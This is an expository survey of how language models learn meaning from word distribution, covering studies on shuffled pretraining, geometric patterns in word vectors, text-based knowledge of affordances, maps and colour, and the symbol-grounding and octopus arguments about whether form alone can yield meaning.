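Weaver saw that no computer could store every possible eleven-word phrase. Current language models can process a context as long as a book, and nearly every such context is new. The model therefore has to compute a vector for the whole context from the words and their arrangement, a process linguists call composition. "The dog bit the man. The victim went to see a" and "The man bit the dog. The victim went to see a" contain the same words, so adding up word vectors would give the same result for both. A language model can compute different vectors for them and predict "doctor" after the first and "vet" after the second.

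Most language models do this with a transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017. Each word starts with a static vector, usually combined with information about its position. In each layer, the network scores how relevant every available word is to the word it is updating, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those words. It adds this average to the word's own vector and processes the result further. After many layers, the vector for "bank" in "the bank approved her mortgage" contains contributions from "approved" and "mortgage". Schütze's sums of neighbouring words' vectors also gave each occurrence of "bank" its own representation, but a transformer learns during training how much weight to give each neighbour.

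A contextual representation gives each occurrence of a word its own vector. ELMo, which Matthew Peters and colleagues introduced in 2018, made such vectors popular. It ran one network through a sentence from left to right and another from right to left, and combined their internal vectors. BERT, released later that year, used a transformer instead. It was trained by masked language modelling, which hides about 15 per cent of the subwords in a passage and has the model predict them from the text on both sides. Chatbots, by contrast, mostly grew out of models that predict the next word. Researchers usually fine-tuned BERT, training it further on labelled examples of a particular task.

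A contextual representation mixes information about the word itself and its surroundings. Cao and colleagues measured which of these mattered more for identifying relations such as synonymy and hypernymy. The word itself tended to matter more in a model that reads left to right, while context mattered more in a masked model and in a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words over several rounds.

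### Language models as models of substitution

In *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis* (2024), Mickus argues that a language model's list of probabilities describes a paradigmatic relation. In "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM", the probable words are mostly days of the week. These words are alternatives for the same position, and only one of them will appear there. The rest of the sentence supplies the syntagmatic constraints.

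Harris could have used such gaps to build classes step by step. Once the names of the days form a class, "The university is closed this Wednesday" and "The library is closed this Sunday" have matching contexts, so "university" and "library" can form a class too. In Harris's procedure a word either belongs to a class or doesn't, but in a language model membership is a matter of degree. Miller and Teibel foresaw that a long context would hardly ever recur in a corpus, but a language model can still estimate which words would fit it.

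Mickus tested the idea by training two small networks, only one of which had information about word positions, on 20 million sentences from Wikipedia and books. The table compares both networks with word2vec's CBOW model. Where it gives a range, the range covers the results for the two kinds of text.

| | With positions | Without positions | Word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word is the actual one | 40–45% | 19–29% | 3% |
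| Ten most probable words have a suitable part of speech | 80–82% | 69–72% | 72% |
| Average number of candidates needed to include the actual word 80% of the time | 42 | 285 | 26,441 |

Mickus considers the first row a flawed measure, since writers often choose an unlikely word and a good model should allow for that. The number of candidates is more informative. The network with positions needed about 47 candidates for a noun and 51 for a verb but only 21 for an article, as one would expect if fewer words can fill a gap for an article.

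The part-of-speech test was lenient. A candidate passed if any part of speech listed for it in Wiktionary matched any listed for the actual word, and 47 per cent of the vocabulary would have passed. The test also checked grammar rather than meaning, so the experiment supports the claim that language models learn which words can fill a gap, but provides little evidence about how similar those words are in meaning.

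### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

Word order clearly helps a model predict words. Sinha and colleagues asked whether it also accounts for BERT's success on other tasks. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within every sentence so that none stayed in its place. Shuffling keeps the same words together in each sentence but destroys most of the grammar. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary sentences. For comparison, they trained another model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes co-occurrence as well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

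| Task | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 92.5 | 89.1 | 66.9 |
| Whether two questions ask the same thing | 91.3 | 91.0 | 85.6 |
| Whether two sentences with mostly the same words are paraphrases | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |

Across all the tasks they scored this way, Sinha and colleagues found that shuffling lowered the average score by only 3.3 points, while random words lowered it by about 18. They concluded that masked language models succeed mostly because they capture how words co-occur.

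Their further tests suggest two reasons for the small loss. When they also shuffled the fine-tuning examples, accuracy fell only slightly on the two tasks about questions, which evidently need little information about word order. It fell noticeably on the other tasks, so for those the model must have learned about word order from the normal sentences used in fine-tuning.

Without fine-tuning, the model trained on shuffled text did clearly worse than the normal model. In one test, the models had to give the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the wrong one in sentences where another noun stood between the verb and its subject. The normal model was right 91 per cent of the time and the model trained on shuffled text 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

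Sinha and colleagues use "distributional" to mean co-occurrence regardless of word order, but Harris counted the position of each element as part of an environment. A large drop in performance from shuffling words would therefore not have been evidence against Harris's hypothesis. The small drop they found shows that popular tests of language understanding required little of the information in a full distribution.

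The shuffled sentences also kept some information about word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into subwords. If "samovar" becomes "sam", "ov" and "ar", these pieces stay in order wherever the word lands, so the model can still learn that neighbouring positions matter. Words in short sentences also tend to keep some of their original neighbours by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's vectors to tell which of two words had come first in a normal sentence. Its accuracy was 80 per cent with the normal model, 72 per cent with the shuffled one, and 50 per cent (chance) with a model that had no information about positions.

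They also tried harder tasks, and shuffling lowered scores by an average of only 1.75 points on two of them but 8.1 points on six others. One of the six is to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names fit the topic equally well, so the reader needs to know who explained the theory to whom. On one set of such sentences, the score fell from 73.5 to 62.9, about the same score as the model without positions. Ravishankar and colleagues note that the makers of two of the tasks with the largest losses had filtered out examples that a model could solve by association alone.

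Recent experiments have shuffled the input to trained models rather than their training corpus, and the effect again depends on the task. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) reports that full scrambling cut the accuracy of two multilingual masked models at guessing hidden words by 91 to 98 per cent, across five languages. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), by contrast, models read written-out reasoning about competition mathematics and extract the answer. A model with pretraining only was still right 78 per cent of the time when the words of the reasoning were in random order, but less than 3 per cent of the time when it was given random words instead. The answer probably remains recognisable among the shuffled words, whereas guessing a hidden word depends on the exact sentence around it.

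### Do shared contexts explain the benefits of pretraining?

If co-occurrence accounts for much of the benefit of pretraining, we still need to explain how. One popular suggestion was that pretraining helps because filling some of the gaps resembles the later task. For example, filling the gap in "I ___ this movie" with "like" or "hate" is practice for judging whether a review is positive. *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (Zhang and Hashimoto, 2021) found that most of the benefit came from other gaps, such as the one in "I like ___ movie".

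Zhang and Hashimoto proposed that masked models learn which words in a sentence depend on each other once the rest of the sentence is known. Pointwise mutual information can't separate such direct links from a shared topic, since "doctor" and "hospital" often co-occur even when neither depends on the other in the sentence. Zhang and Hashimoto estimated the direct links from a model's predictions and joined the words of each sentence into a tree along the strongest ones. About 59 per cent of the links matched a standard grammatical analysis, compared with 56 per cent for a classic method designed to find grammar without labelled examples.

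Chiang and Yogatama (2023), in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits of Masked Language Model Pretraining*, tested an explanation closer to Harris's ideas, that pretraining helps because it teaches a model which words are synonyms. They invented a language with two words for every concept, an A-word and a B-word. Each sentence followed one of two sets of probabilities for which concept comes after which. In the first corpus, the word for a concept was chosen at random each time, so synonyms had the same distribution. In the second, A-words occurred only in sentences that followed one set of probabilities and B-words only in sentences that followed the other, so synonyms had different distributions.

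Chiang and Yogatama pretrained a model on each corpus and then fine-tuned both to recognise certain sequences of concepts. The correct answer never depended on which synonym appeared. They found three effects:

- When the fine-tuning examples mixed A-words and B-words, the model that had seen synonyms in shared contexts learned from fewer examples. It could apply what it learned from one set of words to the other.
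- When the examples contained only A-words and the test only B-words, the model without shared contexts failed completely. The other model succeeded to some extent, but less so as fine-tuning continued. Making 10 per cent of the examples B-words largely prevented this decline.
- When the words stayed the same but the usual order of concepts changed, both models did better than one without pretraining, and by similar amounts. Shared contexts can't explain this benefit.

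They then looked for the effect in BERT on two tasks, one about sentiment and one about whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced a word or phrase with a synonym or paraphrase and measured how much the fine-tuned model's answer changed. They also measured how differently BERT, before fine-tuning, filled a gap next to each expression. If knowledge of synonyms explained the model's ability to handle new wording, the two measurements should rise and fall together, but their correlation stayed below 0.15.

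The result for BERT is weaker evidence than the result for the invented language. A single gap is a crude measure of an expression's distribution, as Chiang and Yogatama acknowledge, and they tested only small models and only synonymy. In the invented language, the benefit that shared contexts don't explain may still come from distribution, because even the corpus without shared contexts had many regularities in which concepts follow which, and these are distributional facts in Harris's sense. The invented-language experiment shows that the similarity of synonyms' contexts explains part of what pretraining contributes, and that a full explanation has to include other patterns in the text.

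### Circles, maps and trees from co-occurrence

Some of the patterns inside language models follow from simple facts about co-occurrence. Researchers have found that vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle, that years form a curve, and that a simple classifier can recover the latitude and longitude of places. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive these shapes from the single assumption that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February, for example, should co-occur as often relative to chance as June and July.

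The four seasons make a small example. In these invented values, 1 means that two words co-occur more often than chance, 0 means as often as chance, and −1 means less often:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) reproduce the table because their dot products equal its values. They lie on a circle in the order of the seasons.

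For the twelve months, the theory predicts that the two strongest patterns are waves that rise and fall once a year, which again give a circle. Weaker patterns have two cycles a year, then three, and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in time. In that case, the size of the wave with n cycles is proportional to:

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

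Here σ is larger when co-occurrence falls off more slowly. The waves get smaller as n grows, so the circle dominates and the faster waves only add ripples. Years don't return to their starting point, so their curve stays open. For places, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map.

Plots of word vectors trained on Wikipedia and of vectors inside large language models closely match the predicted circles and curves. For the 48 contiguous American states, which aren't evenly spaced, the theory gives no exact formula, but numerical predictions and the models' vectors vary slowly and similarly across the map.

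In another test, Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences of one month with another from the Wikipedia table. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", presumably because it is also a verb.) They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words restored the order, but the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" did not. LSA similarly linked "car" and "automobile" through a third word, "engine".

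Nava and Wyart base their prediction about categories within categories on a similar assumption, that the co-occurrence of two words depends, on average, only on the number of steps between them in WordNet's tree. Besides word vectors, they tested the prediction on the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, using trees of 15 words. In both cases, the strongest patterns matched the theory imperfectly, but much better than when the words were randomly reassigned.

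Nava and Wyart's theory also offers a simpler explanation of an earlier finding. Park and colleagues had observed that the step from a general concept to a narrower one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly at right angles to the vector for the general concept. They suggested that this pattern exists because it is useful, since a model could then change a representation from "bird" to "fish" without affecting whether it represents an animal. Nava and Wyart got nearly the same right angles from a formula for co-occurrence alone. The pattern may still be useful to a model, but its presence is not evidence that it arose for that reason.

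Strictly speaking, both theories apply only to word vectors. The match with language models is an empirical observation, and Karkada and colleagues ran their deletion test only on word vectors. The theories also give each word one fixed vector. In a language model, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the month vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer, and neither theory yet explains how this happens.

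### Training signals beyond text

Everything above concerns pretraining on text. Mickus excludes models trained with human feedback, such as ChatGPT, from the list of distributional models, and the leading systems of 2026 also learn from several other signals.

To collect human feedback, a company asks people which of two answers to a request they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the second model rates highly. This training can make a rude reply improbable even if such replies are common in the corpus.

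In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a language model's answers. The model produces many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. If a corpus contained "17 × 24 = 398" more often than the correct "17 × 24 = 408", training on prediction alone would favour the error, and rewarding correct answers would shift the model towards 408.

Many systems also train on images together with text. They learn which words go with which pictures. This is still a kind of co-occurrence, but a word's environment in Harris's sense contains only other linguistic elements, not pictures. A system with tools can also run a program or search the web and receive the result in its context. Training can then reward actions that worked, so the training signal depends on what happened as well as on what people have written.

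After such training, a model still gives each possible next word a probability, but that probability no longer estimates how likely a writer in the corpus would have been to use the word. The abilities of a finished chatbot are therefore weak evidence of what a model can learn from the distribution of words. Models that have had only text pretraining provide better evidence. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* reports that a model with only pretraining extracted answers from shuffled reasoning about as well as a version with further training, so that ability, at least, doesn't depend on the later training signals.

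## What text alone reveals about the perceived world

A model that learns only from text has never seen a colour or picked up an object. Any facts it gets right about colour, size, place or physical action must come from patterns in what people write. There are good reasons to expect such patterns. For example, Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What can language models tell us about human cognition*, note that "summer" and "beach" occur together in conversation because so many people spend summer days by the sea. Facts that people rarely put into words are harder cases, and critics of word vectors tested these first.

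### Unusual uses of ordinary objects

Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, tested LSA on sentences about using objects in new ways. They drew on the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, an action that an object makes possible for a particular body. Sitting is an affordance of a chair for a person but not for an elephant. They argued that people understand a sentence by checking whether the affordances of the things in it fit together, and that vectors with no link to perception or action can't support that check.

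They wrote 18 short scenarios with three endings each. In one, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with leaves, with water or with clothes. They chose the wording so that the possible and impossible endings would be equally close to the rest of the story as measured by LSA, which represents a sentence by the average of its word vectors. Students then rated how much sense each ending made, from 1 ("virtual nonsense") to 7. The table gives the average ratings across all 18 scenarios from the students who judged sense before anything else.

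| Ending | Example | Cosine with the setting | Cosine of the two key words | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but possible | leaves | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Impossible | water | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Closely related | clothes | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.10 |

A second experiment gave each object both a sensible and a senseless ending, in case the impossible objects in the first had simply been odd. In the sensible ending, Kate stuck her broom in the air to get gum off a ceiling tile. In the senseless one, she got down on her hands and knees to scrape beer stains off it. Ratings averaged 5.34 for the sensible endings and 2.25 for the senseless ones, but the cosines were nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.30.

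The third experiment used nouns as verbs. For example, "She booked the leg" followed either a story about a wobbly table and a pile of books or one about a student hunting for a textbook. Readers' paraphrases had the intended meaning, in this case propping up the table, 96 per cent of the time after the first kind of story and 13 per cent after the second. The cosines were again almost equal.

Glenberg and Robertson selected sentences that LSA could not tell apart, so the results don't show how often it fails. LSA also loses word order when it averages word vectors, so it can't represent who does what with which object. But Glenberg and Robertson concluded much more broadly that no system of symbols defined only by other symbols, however elaborate, could tell sensible new combinations from senseless ones. Later models could test that prediction.

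In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) ran the same 18 scenarios through three language models. They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives a word. A word with a probability of 1 in 64 has a surprisal of 6 bits, and one with 1 in 4,096 has 12. In one scenario, Erik dries his feet after wading barefoot. If a model's predictions reflect affordances, "glasses" should have a higher surprisal than "shirt" as the thing he uses.

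BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference between objects that made an action possible and objects that didn't. GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI trained only on text, did show a difference, which contradicts the claim that text can't support the distinction at all. However, GPT-3's surprisal explained only 13 per cent of the variation in new human ratings, while whether the action was possible explained 34 per cent. Surprisal is also an indirect measure of whether an object makes sense, since a sensible object can be unexpected. Jones and colleagues add that the remaining gap could come from GPT-3's lack of a body, but could equally come from its lack of a way to reason step by step.

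More recent results support that second explanation. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new problems in which the usual tool is missing. In one, a nail must be driven in without a hammer, and the right choice is a saucepan. A screwdriver is more closely associated with hammers but useless for the task, so choosing by association gives the wrong answer. Each problem had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. A hundred British adults averaged about 86 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 12 points lower than they did when it had to answer at once, but 85 per cent when the prompt told it to evaluate each object first. The older GPT-3.5 was 47 points behind people on average.

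GPT-4o was also trained on images, so its score shows that a model can solve such problems without a body, but not that it can do so from text alone. It may also solve them differently from people. When asked how they approached the task, 65 per cent of the participants said they visualised it and 23 per cent said they reasoned about the objects' properties.

### Banana peels as musical instruments

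Robert French posed a philosophical version of this challenge using the Turing test, in which an examiner tries to tell a computer from a person by asking written questions. He argued that a computer without human experience would fail if asked to rate, for example, "Flugly" as a name for a glamorous actress or banana peels as musical instruments. He called such questions subcognitive because the answers draw on associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing.

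Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied with a program that counted hits from a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. To rate objects as musical instruments, the program calculated what share of the pages mentioning each object also had "musical instruments" within ten words. It rated the object with the lowest share 1 and the object with the highest share 10.

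| Object | Pages | With "musical instruments" nearby | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana peels | 2,998 | 1 | 1 |
| radios | 1,006,207 | 1,253 | 4 |
| coconut shells | 1,880 | 5 | 10 |

Turney fixed each formula before searching and allowed himself one attempt per question. An informal survey found the answers human-like, but some had very little evidence behind them. The search engine couldn't look for names that sounded like "Flugly", so Turney searched for words beginning with "Flu". The only page with such a word near "actress" was about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. The smells of a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each got a plausible 5, but only because 5 was the default when the search found neither "nice" nor "bad" near them.

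French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the program on new questions. Students thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program rated "lawyers as slimeballs" at 1.06, lower than "lawyers as kangaroos" at 1.17. It also rated "John" the best of 20 names for both a father and a mother. Across all 20 names, the father and mother ratings correlated at 0.99.

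The scores for names were misleading because pages that mention a father usually mention a mother too. Both scores therefore mostly measured how often a name appears on pages about families. French and Labiouse concluded that co-occurrence could not show that fathers are men, but they examined each score separately. Subtracting one of a name's scores from the other would remove most of what the two questions have in common, and might have separated "John" from "Mary". A later method for word vectors relies on this kind of subtraction.

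### Size and danger on a line between opposites

In 2022 Gabriel Grand and colleagues published a method called semantic projection. Cosine similarity gives one number for "cow" and "tiger", although the two animals are alike in size and very different in danger. Semantic projection compares words on one feature at a time. It subtracts the vector for "small" from the vector for "large", which gives a direction that runs from small to large, and then measures how far each animal lies along that direction:

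position of w = w · (large − small) / |large − small|

Suppose that "large" is (3, 2) and "small" is (−1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5. If "cow" is (4, −1), its position is (4×4 − 1×3) / 5 = 2.6. For danger, let "dangerous" be (−1, 3) and "safe" (2, −1), so that the difference is (−3, 4). The same steps for three animals give:

| Animal | Vector | Size | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
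| cow | (4, −1) | 2.6 | −3.2 |
| tiger | (0, 3) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| wasp | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | 2.0 |

The cow ranks first for size and last for danger, although each animal has only one vector. Grand and colleagues defined each end of a scale by averaging over several words, such as "large", "big" and "huge", to reduce the influence of any one word's other uses. They compared positions on these scales with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, including the size of animals and the cost of clothing. The positions and ratings agreed reliably for more than half of the combinations.

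Word vectors can contain information about a feature even when ordinary cosine similarity doesn't reveal it. A person still has to choose the feature and name its two ends. The method then ranks words along that feature but doesn't measure it, so it can't give a cow's length in metres.

### Cities on a map

Places have exact coordinates, so they are a good test of how accurate such information is. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) computed LSA vectors for 50 large American cities from samples of three newspapers, each three to five million words long. They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a flat surface with the most similar ones closest together. If newspapers tend to discuss neighbouring cities in similar contexts, the arrangement should resemble a map.

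The arrangements roughly matched the cities' real locations. The table shows how well the two dimensions of each arrangement correlated with longitude and latitude. The last column compares a city's population with how often its name occurs. For comparison, 28 students in Memphis marked the cities on a blank sheet and guessed their populations.

| Source | Longitude | Latitude | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
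| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Students | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The students placed the cities much more accurately than the text-based maps did, but simple word counts predicted population better than the students did. A correlation of 0.32 means the text accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in latitude, so the maps are imprecise.

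News stories often begin with a city and its state, so "Tennessee" alone might have linked Memphis to Nashville. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often the cities' names occurred within a few words of each other in a collection of a trillion words. These counts did not use state names, and the correlations were still 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude. The approach also works for fictional places. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (Avery, Goldstone and Jones, 2020) cites a study that recovered maps of Middle-earth from Tolkien's novels.

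All these maps show only where places lie relative to one another. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) explains that the text did not distinguish the real arrangement from one with north and south reversed. Classifiers that find latitude and longitude in a language model's vectors don't remove this limit, because researchers train them on the known coordinates of other places.

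### Why writers leave out the obvious

Features such as colour and texture have proved harder to recover. In 2015 Dana Rubinstein and colleagues trained classifiers to predict properties of nouns from four kinds of word vector. They used an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the nouns with a property and wrongly includes few others. The average score reached 0.73 for categories, such as being an animal, but was never above 0.37 for attributes such as size and colour. In 2017 Li Lucy and Jon Gauthier likewise found that standard word vectors failed to encode many of the perceptual features people list for everyday things.

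These results don't contradict those from semantic projection, which is an easier task. When it ranks animals by size, for example, it compares words that already have much in common. A classifier for yellow things has to group bananas with taxis, which will share few neighbouring words because people eat one and ride in the other. A classifier for animals has far more evidence to use, because animals share contexts about eating, breeding and being hunted.

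Writers also have little reason to mention what every reader knows. People usually say "banana" rather than "yellow banana", but they are more likely to mention the colour when the banana is green or brown. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this problem, reporting bias, in 2013. They found that how often people mention an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. Murders, for example, appear in text more often than blinks. Joos had made a similar point in the 1950s about true remarks that nobody bothers to make.

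A larger corpus doesn't correct this bias by itself. Suppose a million words contain "green banana" six times and "yellow banana" four times. A billion words from the same kinds of writers would contain about 6,000 and 4,000. The estimate would be steadier, but "green banana" would still be more common.

More text helps in a different way, because it includes more of the rare passages in which someone states the obvious. Picture books and language courses include sentences such as "bananas are yellow", and people compare other things to the colour of a banana. A table of neighbouring words combines counts from these passages with counts from all the others. A language model can learn that "yellow" is likely after "the colour of a ripe banana is" even if "green" is more likely directly before "banana". The models that Jones and colleagues tested fit this account, since GPT-3 was trained on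 about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and BERT on 3.3 billion words. But GPT-3 was also some 500 times larger than BERT, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the additional text.

People never encounter as much language as GPT-3 was trained on. In *Understanding the role of linguistic distributional knowledge in cognition*, Wingfield and Connell (2022) estimate that someone who talks a normal amount, watches two hours of television a day and reads for an hour takes in about 21 million words a year, or 1.15 billion by the age of 60. GPT-3's success with shirts and glasses therefore shows that the information is in text, but not that a person could extract it from a lifetime of listening and reading. Wingfield and Connell also note that distributional patterns cover only the kinds of experience people have talked or written about.

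### What people born blind know about appearance

People blind from birth offer a human comparison because they learn about colour without seeing it. They learn from more than text, since they can touch a dog's fur and walk around a horse. But they have to learn an elephant's colour from other people, and most have never felt its skin.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour.

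Kim and colleagues tested whether blind people mainly remember descriptions such as "elephants are grey". If so, they should know most about the features that sighted people find easiest to describe. Colour was the easiest to describe, yet blind and sighted participants disagreed about it most. The errors suggested that blind participants had instead reasoned from the kind of animal and where it lived. For example, they tended to give bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

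A weakness of this argument is that sighted people may rarely mention an elephant's colour in conversation, even though they can easily name it when a researcher asks. If reporting bias keeps colour out of ordinary talk, blind people may learn about it from descriptions and still know little, because they have heard so few.

Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied the same year with another possible source. Word vectors trained on text predicted both groups' judgements of how similar the animals looked, so the overall patterns of language could carry information about appearance even if no one described an animal's looks. Kim and colleagues answered that inference is the key for both people and word vectors.

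The two accounts are hard to separate with these data. "Bat" probably shares contexts with the names of birds because bats fly, and a person could reach the same answer by reasoning from flight to wings and a birdlike shape. The correlation shows that the information was available in language, but not whether blind people learned it from word patterns or inferred it from what they knew about the animal. To find out, researchers would need animals for which word patterns suggest one appearance and knowledge of the animal's kind suggests another.

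### Colour and the senses in language models

In an early test of colour in language models, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) measured the distances between the vectors that BERT and similar models computed for colour words. They compared these with the distances between the colours themselves in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distance matches how different two colours look to people. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and the match was better on average for warm colours such as red and orange than for cool ones.

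Like the newspaper maps, this is a match between arrangements. It shows that the vectors place "orange" between "red" and "yellow", but not what orange looks like. A reader could also learn that order from sentences about paint and sunsets.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared a much wider range of features. They took about 4,400 words that people had already rated and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models for the same ratings. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Others measured how much people experience a thing through each sense, including smell and touch, or through actions with a part of the body, such as the hand or foot.

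The models agreed with people most on features unrelated to the senses or bodily action, less on sensory features and least on features about bodily action. This order would be expected if text conveys feelings and opinions well but leaves out much of what people learn by moving and touching. The human ratings were public, so some may have been in the models' training data. That would inflate the agreement, so it can't explain why agreement was poor for actions.

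Models also trained on images matched people more closely on visual features. They differed from the text-only models in other ways, such as size, but greater size alone should have helped with smell and movement as well. That the improvement was concentrated in vision suggests the images supplied something the text had not.

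## The argument over whether form can yield meaning

Models have recovered many facts about colour, size and place from text, and larger corpora may fill some of the remaining gaps. But some philosophers and linguists argue that one part of meaning would still be missing no matter how much text a model had.

### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave this problem its best-known form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains some characters with other characters, so the learner goes from entry to entry without finding out what any of them mean. An adult who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers do, using that language, word frequencies and knowledge of the world. But Harnad thought no one could learn a first language this way, and he added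 in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

In Harnad's solution, only some words need a direct connection to the world. Suppose a child has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight. If someone then explains that a zebra is a horse with stripes, the child could recognise a zebra at first sight. The word "zebra" is grounded through the words that define it. Harnad therefore accepts that language can teach people about things they have never seen, but only once they have some grounded words to start from.

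Harnad was arguing against the theory that the mind manipulates symbols by rules that depend only on their shapes. As Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), his argument applies only to symbolic AI, the kind of system that theory describes. Harnad even proposed neural networks as a way to connect names to things, but the networks he had in mind received sensory input. A network that receives only text is in much the same position as the dictionary learner, even though it computes with vectors.

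### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar case against language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which speakers use them. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. Like Firth, who counted the situation as part of meaning, they look beyond the text. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

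1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives forms and nothing else.
3. Forms alone don't contain enough information to reconstruct the relation.
4. Therefore, such a model can't learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. It gives the example of two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, but it can still pass for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. When a bear chases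 A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

Bender and Koller use the story to make two claims: that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, and that its messages will eventually reveal this. The bear example is weak evidence for the second claim, because the octopus has read only the conversations of two people, who may never have discussed bears or weapons. Bender and Koller reply that more text wouldn't help, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a model can also generalise from old messages to new ones without learning meaning in their sense. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, though their training includes more than text.

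### Two islands with the same text

For reference, at least, the premise that form is not enough can be proved with a small example. Suppose the people of two islands use copper and silver coins, but have swapped both the words for the coins and everything they do with them:

| | First island | Second island |
|---|---|---|
| "blick" | copper coin | silver coin |
| "dax" | silver coin | copper coin |
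| Price of a loaf | one copper coin | one silver coin |
| Value of the dearer coin | twelve copper coins | twelve silver coins |

Suppose people on both islands write the same text, letter for letter. It includes "A loaf costs one blick", "A dax is worth twelve blicks" and "A boat costs forty daxes", and all three sentences are true on both islands.

Any method of learning from text gets the same input on both islands, so it produces the same result, whether that is a table of counts or a trained network. If the learner is then shown one coin of each metal and asked for a dax, choosing silver is right on the first island and wrong on the second. If both islands are equally likely, no method can do better than guessing. More text doesn't help as long as it is the same on both islands.

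The learner can still work out that a boat costs 480 blicks, which is correct on both islands. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) makes the general point that distribution can show that two words are similar in meaning, but not what they mean. The example supports Bender and Koller's claim about what the octopus lacks, but it counts against their claim that this lack must show in its messages. A reply that suits one island suits the other equally well, so a test in text can't reveal that the learner has mixed up the coins, and someone would have to show it the actual coins to find out.

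The swap is harder to maintain in realistic text. If the islanders write that blicks are reddish, the swap holds only if "reddish" and the words for other reddish things also refer to different things on the two islands. For a learner who starts with no grounded words, the swap could in principle extend through the whole vocabulary. But a learner who already knows what "reddish" refers to can pick out the copper coin, just as Harnad's child can pick out the zebra.

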